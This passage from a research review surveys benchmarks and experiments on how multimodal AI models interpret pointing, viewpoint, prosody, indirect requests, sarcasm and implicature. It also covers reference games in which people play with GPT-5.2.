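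Ferret, a model designed to connect phrases with parts of a picture, found the right ball from people's descriptions 69.2% of the time, the highest rate of any model. When GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 gave the descriptions, human listeners found the right ball 64.9% and 55.7% of the time. People often described the ball's position relative to themselves or the listener, whom the speaker could always see, while the models mostly used other objects in the room as reference points. Viewpoint still matters in such descriptions, because a ball that is left of a chair for the speaker may be right of it for the listener.

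A small amount of training reduced some of the models' trouble as speakers. Tang and colleagues collected fewer than 200 descriptions from LLaVA-1.5, recorded which ball listeners chose after each one, and trained the model on the results. Its success rate with human listeners rose from 58.9% to as much as 69.3%, higher than GPT-4o's.

Nobody appears to have run this game with the newest models. A related test from September 2026 included GPT-5.4, and the results suggest that viewpoint was still a problem. In *Contextual Observer Grounding*, Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026) gave models up to 30 pictures of a simulated house and a sentence such as "While replacing the bulb, I spotted the book to the left of the bed." The model had to infer that the speaker had been standing at the lamp, imagine the bed from there, and mark where the book, which was not in the pictures, would be.

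Two other versions of the question gave the model more help. In one, the sentence named the floor lamp. In the other, the model received a single picture from the speaker's position and only had to place the book to the left of the bed. The table gives the average distance between the model's mark and the correct point, as a percentage of the picture's width.

| Model | Speaker's position implied | Speaker's position named | Speaker's view supplied |
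|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoPoint 8B | 29.4% | 28.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.5% | 31.1% | 18.9% |
| InternVL3 38B | 37.2% | 36.4% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4 | 46.3% | 46.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

As a rough baseline, always marking the middle of the picture would give an average error of about 38% if the targets were spread evenly over it. Naming the lamp hardly helped any model. The models may have already inferred where the speaker was, or they may have ignored the speaker's position, in which case the extra words would not have helped either. Some errors remained when the models had the speaker's view, so placing an unseen object relative to a visible one is evidently hard for them even without a change of viewpoint.

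Making the viewpoint explicit seems to help. Shirasaka and colleagues found that models did better when they broke the spatial reasoning into steps. *LeRF* (2026) describes a method in which the model first finds the person or object whose viewpoint matters, then draws directions from that viewpoint onto the picture. The model was substantially more accurate when it looked at the marked picture.

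### Following a pointing finger

Speakers can often point to something instead of describing it. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026) gives the example "put the cup on that one", an instruction nobody can follow without seeing the gesture. It tests whether a system can make an animated figure point at the right thing. Other researchers have tested whether models can tell what a person is pointing at, usually in pictures taken from the viewpoint of someone wearing smart glasses.

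*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called EgoPoint-Bench. It has 10,567 questions about simulated scenes, in which the researchers placed an artificial hand with its finger pointing at a chosen object. Another 1,162 questions are about real images from eight volunteers wearing smart glasses. The questions refer to the object as "the object I am pointing at", "that thing over there" or "this". They ask what the object is, what it does, where it is and what is written on it, and some include false assumptions. The table shows average scores out of 100. Random answers to the questions with fixed options scored about 30.

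| | Simulated scenes | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 58.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B after fine-tuning | 82.2 | 71.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 48.8 | 47.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B after fine-tuning | 73.2 | 54.5 |

Over both sets, people averaged 95.9 and the best model without fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 62.7. Most of the 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL 8B that the researchers checked by hand were failures to find the object. The model either chose something close to the fingertip or ignored the hand and chose something prominent elsewhere. In one image, the user pointed at a white jacket, but perspective made the finger look closer to a brown one, and both models answered about the brown jacket. Mentioning the gesture didn't reliably help. On the real images, Gemini 3 Pro scored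 about 73 whether the question used "the object I am pointing at" or "this".

The researchers fine-tuned the eight open-weight models by training a small set of added parameters on simulated scenes only. The models improved by 15 to 25 points overall, but by less on real images. The average overstates how much some of them improved at following a pointing finger. On real images, LLaVA-1.5's score for questions about what an object is or looks like rose by only one point, while its score for trick questions rose from 69 to 95. It may have learned to expect false assumptions. Qwen3-VL 8B made a more convincing gain, from 48 to 60 on the questions about the object. Qwen3-VL 32B became worse at reading text on real objects after the training.

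*Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could locate an object that someone was pointing at. The model received an image, the position of the hand and a vague phrase such as "this object", and had to draw a box around the object. The data set, EgoPoint-Ground, has 15,338 images, about 39% of them taken with smart glasses and the rest edited or generated. On the real images, 92% of people's boxes overlapped the correct box by at least half, compared with 70% for the best existing model, Qwen3-VL 8B. On questions about the object, people were right 88% of the time, while the best model, LLaVA-OneVision 8B, was right 54% of the time.

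The same team got better results from Qwen3-VL by having it work through the geometry. The model estimated the finger's direction, extended an imaginary line from the hand, kept only the objects near that line, and then compared them with the phrase. This raised the share of sufficiently accurate boxes on real images from 70% to 82%. The comparison includes none of the strongest commercial models, and nobody appears to have published pointing scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

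Pointing directly at one object is also an unusually clear gesture. *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) tested the gestures people made while describing unfamiliar, made-up objects to each other over video. A network given only the speaker's movements identified the object 19.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% by chance. Speech alone was much more informative, and adding gesture to it gave a small but consistent improvement. So in most conversation, gestures are one clue among several. Surroundings can be another, and separate benchmarks test whether a picture makes clear what someone making an indirect request wants.

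### What the voice adds to the words

"I really love this place!" can be sincere or sarcastic, and a transcript doesn't show which. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a transcript loses by leaving out prosody (the melody of speech, including its pitch, speed and loudness). They trained some classifiers on recordings and others on transcripts, then compared how much each kind reduced uncertainty about what a speaker was doing.

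Researchers measured uncertainty in bits. Half of their 690 lines from television comedies were sarcastic, so before reading or hearing a line there was one bit of uncertainty about whether it was sarcastic, as with a coin toss. Hearing the line removed about 0.22 bits, of which 0.20 came from information missing from the words. Recordings carried more than ten times as much information as transcripts about sarcasm, and also about which of ten emotions a podcast speaker was expressing. For telling questions from other sentences, recordings carried only 2.4 times as much, because English usually marks questions with word order. Speakers do sometimes mark a question by voice alone, as in "You're leaving already?"

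Every classifier received a single sentence, which favored the recordings over the transcripts. In Grice's example of "a fine friend", the listeners recognize the irony because they know about the betrayal, which a transcript of the whole conversation might have revealed. The text classifiers were also versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and a stronger model might have extracted more information from the words. The factor of ten therefore probably exaggerates how much information a transcript would lose in a longer conversation.

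Emphasis is a subtler use of the voice. Someone who says "I didn't break your mug" with stress on "I" suggests that somebody else did. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used audiobooks in which a program had graded every word as not emphasized, emphasized or strongly emphasized, based on its pitch, loudness and length. The systems had to predict this grade, and most were given only the text.

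| Method | Input | Words graded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio 7B, when asked | Recording | 39.2% |
| Grading every word as not emphasized | None | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, when asked, without examples | Text | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, when asked, with 500 examples | Text | 62.0% |
| Giving each word its most common grade | Text | 62.0% |
| Simple classifier on Qwen3.8's internal activity | Text | 66.7% |
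| Best text model after fine-tuning | Text | 68.8% |
| Best classifier on a speech model's internal activity | Recording | 84.7% |

The paper's title refers to a comparison between Qwen3.8's answers and the simple classifier. Even with 500 examples in the prompt, the model's answers were no better than looking up each word's usual grade. The classifier, which used the model's internal activity, did better. To check that it hadn't simply learned the usual grades, the researchers trained the same classifier on the vectors that represent each word before the model takes in its context. It scored only 62.9%, so most of the additional information came from how the model processed the sentence. Asking the question in other ways and adjusting the model's probabilities didn't close the gap between the model's answers and the classifier.

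The models seem to follow a crude rule about where emphasis goes. GPT-4o gave the strongest grade to the last word of a sentence 81% of the time, compared with 32% for readers. More reasoning didn't fix the problem, as GPT-5.5 was right on 58.8% of words in a smaller test of 200 sentences.

A text model might still be unable to work out a particular speaker's emphasis even if it reported everything it had represented. Two people who read the same passage aloud agreed on the emphasis grade of 64% of the words, and text models predict something like the reading that different speakers share. Classifiers on speech models followed the person they heard, with one agreeing with that reader on 80% of words and with another reader of the same text on 66%. Hearing the voice added about 16 points, far more than the 4.7-point gap between Qwen3.8's answers and its internal activity.

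For Qwen2-Audio, which did receive the recording, the gap was much larger. A simple classifier using its internal activity scored 74.4%, but its own answers were less accurate than calling every word unemphasized would have been. When allowed to answer freely, it mostly repeated the numbered words without grading them. Its low score therefore reflects a failure to carry out the task more than a failure to hear emphasis.

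*Represented but Ignored* (2026) gives better evidence that audio models fail to use information they have extracted from speech. It tested four models, including Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and Phi-4-MM, on recordings of the same words spoken in different ways. In seven of eleven combinations of a model and a type of contrast, information about the voice was still present in the network's late layers but only partly affected the answer. Pushing the network's activity in the relevant direction changed its answers, but a push strong enough to correct all the errors also caused mistakes on some recordings it had judged correctly. Riedler and colleagues had a similar problem when they pushed models toward asking for clarification. *Represented but Ignored* didn't test models that generate speech directly, and its results may not apply to them.

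### Unspoken cues in live interaction

In conversation, a listener has to combine a speaker's words, voice, facial expressions and gestures, and respond to what they convey. *UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine "digital humans", systems that answer with a talking animated figure. Its 216 video clips each show someone conveying a need without stating it. Annotators recorded what each speaker wanted and which words, sounds and movements showed it. In one clip, a man says "I'm dead" while talking about quitting his job. One system, Tavus, asked whether he was joking and missed his distress.

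An automated judge rated every reply from −3 to +3 on how natural, appropriate and human-like it looked and sounded, and on how well it met the need behind each kind of cue. All nine systems had positive averages on the first measure, from 1.01 to 2.03. On the second, most systems responded reasonably well to the purpose of the speaker's words, such as sharing an experience or complaining, and Tavus had the highest average at 1.24. But every system had a negative average on each of the four visible cues: facial expression, gaze, head movements and gestures.

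A system can therefore look convincing and still respond poorly. Emma, a commercial system, had the highest rating for how human its own visible behavior seemed (1.94), but averaged between −0.15 and −0.08 for its responses to the speaker's visible cues. These scores are only slightly below zero. On the judge's scale, zero means an ordinary reply that fits a cue calling for no special response, and all nine systems averaged between −0.35 and −0.02 on visible cues. The ranking includes no people, so it isn't clear how high a sympathetic person would score.

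The main reason for caution is the judge, which read other AI models' descriptions of the speaker and the reply instead of watching the clips. A description that left out a glance could therefore have affected the score. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet systematically compared the judge's ratings with people's. The clips also showed people who were not talking to the systems. Each system replied once, and the speaker had no chance to correct a misunderstanding.

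## Benchmarks of implied meaning in pictures and dialogue

Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want the listener to close a window, but the listener can only work that out by noticing that a window is open. Several research groups have made multiple-choice tests from remarks like this, paired with pictures that show the context. Others have made similar tests from text alone, which help show how much of the difficulty comes from the pictures.

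### How the items work

To make a test item, researchers pair an ambiguous remark with a picture that favors one meaning. They write each wrong answer to match a particular mistake, such as taking the words literally or ignoring the picture.

One example, in Korean, comes from *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026). The person on the right of the picture says, "I think that spot over there is empty." The model has to choose the purpose of the remark from four options:

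- to explain that there is an empty space
- to reproach a driver who hasn't noticed the space
- to tell someone to run over and claim it
- to suggest parking there

The right answer is the suggestion to park. A driver who needs a space has no use for a remark that only reports one, so by Grice's maxim of relation the speaker probably means that the driver should take it. Someone who took the words literally would choose the explanation. The instruction to run over would make more sense in a crowded food court, so the picture should rule it out. The reproach is harder to rule out, because an annoyed passenger might use the same words and a still picture doesn't convey tone of voice.

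### Indirect requests

In *VAGUE*, Nam, Ahn and colleagues (2024) built 1,677 items from 1,144 film scenes and 533 frames of everyday video. In each item, a speaker outside the picture hints that a person in it should do something. GPT-4o wrote a direct request that suited the picture, turned it into sarcastic, humorous and idiomatic hints, and then wrote the answers. People rated the requests, chose the best hint for each picture and discarded weak items.

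One wrong answer takes the hint literally, and another fits an imaginary scene where someone might make the same remark. The third resembles the right answer but involves an object that isn't in the picture. In one item, for example, the speaker might want someone to move a car because it is in a handicapped parking spot or in front of a fire hydrant, and which reason applies depends on the picture.

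The researchers gave models the remark alone, with a short caption the model had written for the picture, or with the picture itself. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the film scenes, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Remark alone | With caption | With picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 11.1 | 25.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 29.6 | 55.6 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.2 | 62.4 | 60.6 |
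| GPT-4o | 46.4 | 69.5 | 65.1 |

All four models did much better with the picture than without it. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored below chance when given only the remark, presumably because it tended to pick the literal answer.

On 400 of the best items, the human baseline was 94%, compared with 72% for the best model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B. Literal interpretations made up 60 of that model's 111 errors and 183 of the weaker LLaVA-OneVision 7B's 236. Nam and colleagues conclude that models see the picture well enough but reason poorly about it. This conclusion fits the open-weight models better than GPT-4o, which chose the literal answer 63 times and the imaginary scene 61 times. The human baseline came from one student researcher who specialized in human cognition and language models. It shows that a careful reader can find the intended answers, but not how much ordinary people would disagree about them.

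READI, the benchmark that includes the parking item, has only 102 items, 57 in Korean and 45 in English, with generated pictures. Kim and colleagues sorted the requests into three levels of indirectness. "Can you open the window?" is at level 1, because people conventionally use such questions as requests. "I wish we had some fresh air" is at level 2, because it hints at what the speaker wants. "The air feels stuffy" is at level 3, because it mentions neither the window nor any wish. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the eight models, including a run with the pictures shuffled so that they no longer matched the remarks.

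| Model and language | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All | All, with shuffled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, English | 93 | 100 | 87 | 93 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2, English | 93 | 100 | 53 | 82 | 73 |
| Qwen3 8B, English | 93 | 93 | 40 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 3, Korean | 100 | 89 | 83 | 88 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2, Korean | 100 | 82 | 67 | 78 | 65 |
| Qwen3 8B, Korean | 100 | 48 | 44 | 52 | 50 |

Gemini 3 was the best model in both languages. The models' most common mistake was to treat a request as a plain statement, even when the picture showed a cluttered room or a troubled face. The sharp drop at level 3 in English is based on few items, probably 15 per level, since all the English scores are multiples of one fifteenth. If so, Gemini 3's lead over GPT-5.2 at that level is five items. There is no human baseline, so it is unclear whether people would do better than Gemini 3 on the vaguest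 remarks.

Shuffling the pictures lowered Gemini 3's score by only 13 points in English and 7 in Korean, so many items must be answerable from the remark and the options alone. In one level 1 item, a student asks to borrow someone's notes from yesterday's class, and the right answer is that she wants to borrow the notes.

### Irony and plain mismatch

Sarcasm often depends on a clash between a caption and its picture, as when someone posts a photograph of a burnt pizza with the caption "Chef of the year". A caption about a bowl of salad would also clash with the photograph, but it wouldn't seem sarcastic. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) tested whether models can tell the two kinds of clash apart.

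One benchmark pairs each of 1,000 pictures with three captions: the sarcastic one from the original social-media post, a model-written literal description of the picture, and a description of a different picture that looks similar. For each of the 3,000 pairs, the model being tested answers yes or no to whether the caption is sarcastic. Random guessing would get all three captions for a picture right 12.5% of the time.

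| | Sarcastic caption | Mismatched caption | Literal caption | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 100% | 93.5% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 62.5% | 85.9% | 43.1% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 13.9% | 99.3% | 84.8% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, reasoning in steps | 70.8% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 26.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL seldom answered yes, so it rejected nearly every mismatched caption but also missed most of the sarcasm. A score of how strongly it leaned toward yes was higher for the sarcastic pair in 90% of comparisons between a sarcastic and a mismatched pair. The model therefore had relevant information, but its threshold for answering yes was too high. Reasoning in steps made it answer yes more often to both kinds of caption, and that share fell to 73%. LLaVA answered yes too readily and called more than half of the literal captions sarcastic.

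The main test used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a smaller additional check, Qwen3-VL 32B was right on 86.5% of the sarcastic and mismatched captions and on all three captions for 63.7% of pictures. Two human annotators who judged 400 pairs scored 85.8% and 67.5% on the same measures, so this larger 2025 model roughly matched them.

That result may depend little on the pictures. A simple classifier that read only the captions identified the sarcastic ones with 99.6% accuracy, because people had written those and models had written the rest. More than a third of the sarcastic captions contained a placeholder for a user's name. To find out whether the tested models relied on such clues, Mukhametsharip and colleagues altered the captions without changing how they related to the pictures. When they added a false claim about text in the picture to the mismatched captions, LLaVA's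 accuracy on them fell from 86% to 9%.

### What a speaker doesn't know

Someone who says that at least four students passed an exam probably doesn't know the exact number, just as the speaker in Grice's example who says a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" probably doesn't know the town. "A hexagon has at least five sides" therefore sounds odd from someone who knows it has six, while "more than four sides" sounds less odd. Some linguists attribute this implication of ignorance mainly to the phrase "at least", and others to the context.

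Cho and Maeng (2025) varied both the picture and the wording in *The influence of visual and linguistic cues on ignorance inference*. Each picture showed eight boxes, four of which visibly contained an object such as an apple. Either all the boxes were open, or two of the other four were closed and might hold more apples. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to judge whether a sentence suited the picture. The sentence was "There are four apples in the boxes", or the same with "at least four" or "more than three" in place of "four". In an earlier experiment with playing cards, people had found "at least" most acceptable when some cards were face down.

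The wording influenced both models more than the boxes did. Each accepted "at least four" most often, whether or not any boxes were closed. Closing two boxes made GPT-4o less likely to accept the plain "four", which is sensible, and slightly more likely to accept "at least four". It had no significant effect on GPT-4o's answers about "more than three". It made Gemini only slightly more likely to accept "at least four" and "more than three".

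It isn't clear how much this reveals about whether models infer a speaker's ignorance. With four apples in view, "at least four" and "more than three" are true in both pictures, so a model could accept them without considering what the speaker knows. Gemini accepted the plain "four" least often, possibly because it miscounted. A model that counts five apples will reject "four" but accept the other two phrases, and the researchers had shrunk the pictures to 224 pixels square. They did not test people on the same pictures.

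### Combining text, pictures and sound

*TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds sound, with 327 questions in English and Chinese that each combine a text, an image and an audio clip. The questions are designed so that any two of these leave at least two possible answers and all three leave only one. For example, a text might leave open who "she" is, a picture might narrow it down to two women, and a voice might settle which one.

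The questions come in 86 groups. Within a group, one cue, such as the tone of voice, changes from question to question, and the right answer changes with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best results of the 14 systems. The table compares it with people, who answered 100 of the questions.

| What they received | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Text, image and sound | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Text and image | 82.9% | 68.3% |
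| Text and sound | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Image and sound | 55.4% | 46.7% |
| Text only | 85.7% | 41.8% |
| Everything, but no answer options | 18.4% | 88.4% |

With everything available, the model scored within 5 points of people on single questions, but it answered every question in a group correctly for only 71.2% of groups, compared with 91.6% for people. It often gave a plausible answer without tracking the cue that should have changed it.

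The strangest result is Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with text alone. It got whole groups of questions right 42.6% of the time, although the text was supposed to leave the answer open. If the text had been identical for every question in a group, the model would have given much the same answer each time and got some wrong. The wording of those questions or options must have differed in ways that gave the answers away, although people didn't pick up on this. Kang and colleagues attribute the high scores to such shortcuts.

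The score fell to 18.4% without answer options, which supports the researchers' view that models are better at selecting an interpretation than producing one. Two AI models graded the free answers, and empty or malformed answers counted as wrong, so some of the drop could reflect grading or formatting. The researchers also report that the model did worse when the text, image and sound were each ambiguous. However, the scores they give for the three levels of ambiguity average about 94%, which doesn't match the overall score of 90.4%.

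### The same inferences without pictures

Strong models already do very well on implied meaning in text. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on 1,886 items in English and Mandarin, covering irony, humor, deceit, indirect requests and other phenomena. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 93% across tasks in both languages. On the harder items, which came from television comedies, it mostly outscored the ten native speakers tested in each language.

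| Comedy dialogue | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English: humor | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| English: irony | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| English: broken maxims | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Mandarin: humor | 85.0% | 66.5% |
| Mandarin: irony | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Mandarin: broken maxims | 90.0% | 91.0% |

The humor scores may overstate the model's ability because the right answer was the original punchline, and the English scripts came from *The Big Bang Theory*, which may have been in the model's training data. The researchers replaced the characters' names to reduce this risk.

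The other models usually did worse than people, and their errors tended to be too literal. On Mandarin irony, 76% of the models' errors were literal interpretations, compared with 15% of people's. Telling the models to reason step by step slightly raised the share of literal errors, and telling them to consider the speaker's mental state lowered it. The pictures are therefore not necessarily the cause of the literal errors in VAGUE.

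*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning affects one kind of implicature. It asked models whether the speaker of a sentence such as "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Answering yes adds the usual implicature, while answering no keeps to the logical meaning, since "some" is still true if all of them play. The study compared the same model with reasoning on and off.

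In Qwen3-8B, reasoning cut the share of "not all" interpretations from 39% to 1%. Of 40 open-weight models, 30 shifted reliably toward the logical reading of "some" or "or". GPT-5 gave the "not all" interpretation about 21 points less often at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. When the researchers interrupted Qwen3-8B's reasoning at various points and made it answer, the share of "not all" answers rose from 36% at the start to 52% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1% by the end. The model's reasoning apparently included the everyday meaning early on and later led to the logical one.

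Not every model behaved this way. Reasoning made two versions of DeepSeek-V4 more likely to infer "not all". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so with yes-or-no answers but not with three options. Reasoning also tended to help with implicatures that depend on the situation, such as when someone answers a question about fingerprints with "I wore gloves." On one set of indirect answers, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points.

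In some experiments, adults were less likely to reject "Some elephants are mammals" when they had to hurry, though other researchers dispute what this shows. Interpreting "some" as "not all" or as "possibly all" isn't strictly an error, so Kou and colleagues recommend reporting which interpretation a model chooses as well as its accuracy. The choice can matter in practice, because a user who writes that some of the tests failed usually doesn't mean that they may all have failed.

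### Whether pictures lower scores

Scores across benchmarks give no clear evidence that pictures make implied meaning much harder for the strongest models to understand. Gemini 3 scored 93% in English and 88% in Korean on READI, close to Gemini 3.5 Flash's results on text. But the tests used different items and models, and READI can be partly solved without its pictures.

Tests that present the same item in two forms are more informative. In VAGUE, two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored a few points higher on film scenes when given their own captions instead of the pictures. The captions mainly reduced visual errors, such as choosing an object that wasn't there, and had little effect on literal errors. Most of the open-weight models did better with the pictures, probably because their captions left out too much. LLaVA-OneVision's score rose from 29% to 37% when it received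 GPT-4o's captions instead of its own. In TRIAD, replacing the image with a description or the sound with a transcript recovered only part of the full score, so a description can't replace the original when it omits the detail that matters.

Cho and Maeng suggest that a deeper cause is training on matching pictures with text, which they argue teaches models surface associations rather than reasoning about context. This may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most multimodal models include a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text. The high scores on PILAPS suggest that Gemini 3.5 Flash can make these inferences when the relevant context is in words.

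When models can guess answers from the text, it is also hard to measure how many points they lose by misreading pictures. A model that scores 80% with the wrong pictures can lose at most 20 points by misreading the right ones. VAGUE limits this guessing better than the other benchmarks with pictures, since no model got half of its items right from the remark alone, but it tested old models. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and nobody appears to have published those models' scores on these benchmarks.

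### How reliable the right answers are

Multiple-choice scoring treats one interpretation as correct, but people often disagree. In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) had annotators read 300 short scenes, without pictures, and choose which of eight emotions the speaker felt. In one scene, someone whose sibling is going out again just before dinner says, "I can make dinner again, don't worry about me." One annotator chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy. A reviewer settled on sadness because the scene describes growing resentment.

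All three annotators agreed on 43 scenes, exactly two agreed on 163, and all three differed on 94. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.21 overall and ranged from 0.06 for changes of subject to 0.25 for sarcasm. The researchers argue that much of the disagreement reflects real ambiguity. In 38 of the 94 scenes where all three differed, the annotators agreed on whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral.

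The best of seven models matched the official answer 25% of the time. Chun and colleagues compare this with "human majority agreement" of 54%, but that figure is the share of scenes on which exactly two of the three annotators agreed, not a human accuracy score. A better comparison is how often any two annotators chose the same emotion, which was 32% of the time. Of the 900 pairs of annotators (three per scene), 292 matched, with three matches from each of the 43 unanimous scenes and one from each of the 163 majority scenes. A fourth person might match the official answers somewhat more often than 32% of the time, since a majority's choice varies less than an individual's, but the gap between models and people is probably much smaller than the gap between 25% and 54% suggests.

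Some of the models' errors were also formatting failures. With the simplest prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no readable answer 37% of the time, and those responses counted as wrong. The models still differed in kind from people, because they did worst on sarcasm, where the annotators agreed most.

Agreement was higher in the benchmarks with pictures. Kappa was 0.52 for sarcasm in PragMatch and 0.84 for the answers to a sample of items in TRIAD, where the annotators had written and reviewed the items themselves. People in PragMatch still missed 28.5% of the captions labeled as sarcastic, which may be because readers need to know who posted a caption and why, or because some of the labels are wrong.

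When a model writes the items, there is also no speaker whose intention could settle a dispute. The official answer in VAGUE is the request that GPT-4o started from, and the human raters could only judge whether it suited the picture. GPT-4o had the highest score on the remarks alone, but having written them itself doesn't explain much of that score, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no part in writing them, was only 3 points behind on the film scenes.

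A remark's implied meaning also depends on the community. All the CEI annotators were students in one course at Kenyon College in Ohio. In READI, models often missed Korean requests that relied on food customs, group norms, differences between generations or words that imitate sounds. A model that takes such a remark as a plain observation may be right by English-speaking conventions but still be marked wrong. Training for Korean helped some models but didn't guarantee the highest score. HyperCLOVA, a Korean commercial model, scored 79% on the Korean items, slightly above its 78% in English, while Gemini 3 scored 88%.

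The Mandarin versions of the English items in PILAPS use adapted names, idioms and cultural references instead of direct translations, which reduces the risk of testing knowledge of foreign customs. The four models from American developers still averaged 66% in English and 56% in Mandarin, while the four from Chinese developers averaged 67% in English and 71% in Mandarin.

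## Live experiments that pair people with models

In a multiple-choice test, the speaker never learns how the model interpreted a remark, so neither can correct a misunderstanding. Several research teams have therefore had people and multimodal models play many rounds of reference games together in a chat. Each player can learn from the other's replies and choices, and researchers can see whether the two build common ground. GPT-5.2 is the newest model to have played with people in these experiments. Nobody appears to have run one with GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

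### How pairs of people play

Most of the experiments adapt a game that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs ran with eight pairs of Stanford students. The two students in each pair sat at tables separated by an opaque screen, each with the same 12 tangrams on cards. One student, the director, had the cards laid out in a fixed order, and the other, the matcher, had to put their own cards in that order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they played six rounds with a new order each time.

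Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. The number of turns they took per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating" with two arms sticking out, and ended up calling it "the ice skater".

Directors also needed fewer words as the cards ran out, because fewer figures remained that the matcher could confuse with the target. In the first round, descriptions shortened by 4.6 words with each position in the order. By the sixth round the drop was only 0.4 words, though it would have stayed as steep if directors had only been ruling out the remaining figures. The pairs had by then agreed on names such as "the ice skater", which are equally short however many figures remain.

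Matchers helped shape the descriptions. In the first round, they asked for more description in 36% of placements, and in 37% they suggested a detail and asked the director to confirm it. One matcher answered a rambling description with "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director accepted this and used it in the next round.

Pairs also preferred names that described the whole figure, such as "skater." Once two people see the figure as a skater, they agree on which parts are the arms and legs, whereas a listener given a list of triangles has to work out how they fit together. By the sixth round, 77% of references relied on whole-figure comparisons alone.

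The students misplaced only 2% of the figures, so their accuracy had little room to rise. Accuracy did rise in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019), where pairs played the game online with typed messages. In 83 pairs, matchers chose wrongly a little more than a fifth of the time in the first round, and most pairs were almost perfect by the last. These results exclude eight pairs who seemed to be guessing or rushing.

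Directors in that study shortened a figure's description more after the matcher had picked it correctly than after a mistake. The effect did not carry over to the next figure. Three quarters of matchers sent at least one message in the first round, and 4% did in the last. Different pairs settled on different names, and words that a director had first used for only one figure were the most likely to stay in use. So people shorten their descriptions in response to evidence that a partner has understood, not just with practice.

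### Baskets with GPT-5.2

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (January 2026), Zeng, Li and colleagues tried all four ways of pairing people and GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model. They replaced the tangrams with photographs of 12 baskets, most of which have no obvious names, and added six more baskets to the matcher's set. The players typed freely, kept the same roles for four rounds and saw their results after each one. The researchers told participants that their partner might be a person or an AI. They ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly.

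| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Correct in round 1 | Average change per round | Words in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | about 450 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not reliable) | most of the four |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | about 900 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | 1,355 |

Pairs of people finished above 90%, while pairs of models fell to 77%. People with a model as director did worst by the end, since losing 15 points a round would take them from 85% to around 40%. Human pairs also used about 75 fewer words each round, while model pairs used 1,384 words in the last round, slightly more than in the first.

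Zeng and colleagues also measured lexical overlap, the share of words in a basket's description that were repeated from its description in the previous round. It was above 50% for human pairs and at least 60% for model pairs. The overlap came from different behavior, since human pairs kept a few useful words and dropped the others, while GPT-5.2 kept producing much the same caption of about 37 words per basket. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, the overlap started at the human level but dropped in the third and fourth rounds because the model added new details nobody had asked for.

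The transcripts help explain why accuracy fell. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. In one game, a person spent two rounds working out which of two similar baskets the model meant, and got it right both times. In the third round, the model described a basket with a cat's head instead. In the fourth, it described one the person had already placed, and when the person pointed this out, it answered that the placement was correct. Human partners could refer to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time".

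Participants rated human partners as more capable than GPT-5.2. On a scale from 1 to 5, directors gave people an average of 4.7 and the model 2.6, and matchers gave them 4.8 and 2.8. Matchers with a human director rated the improvement in their collaboration at 4.9, and those with a model as director rated it at 2.1. Some matchers began by asking the model questions and later gave up.

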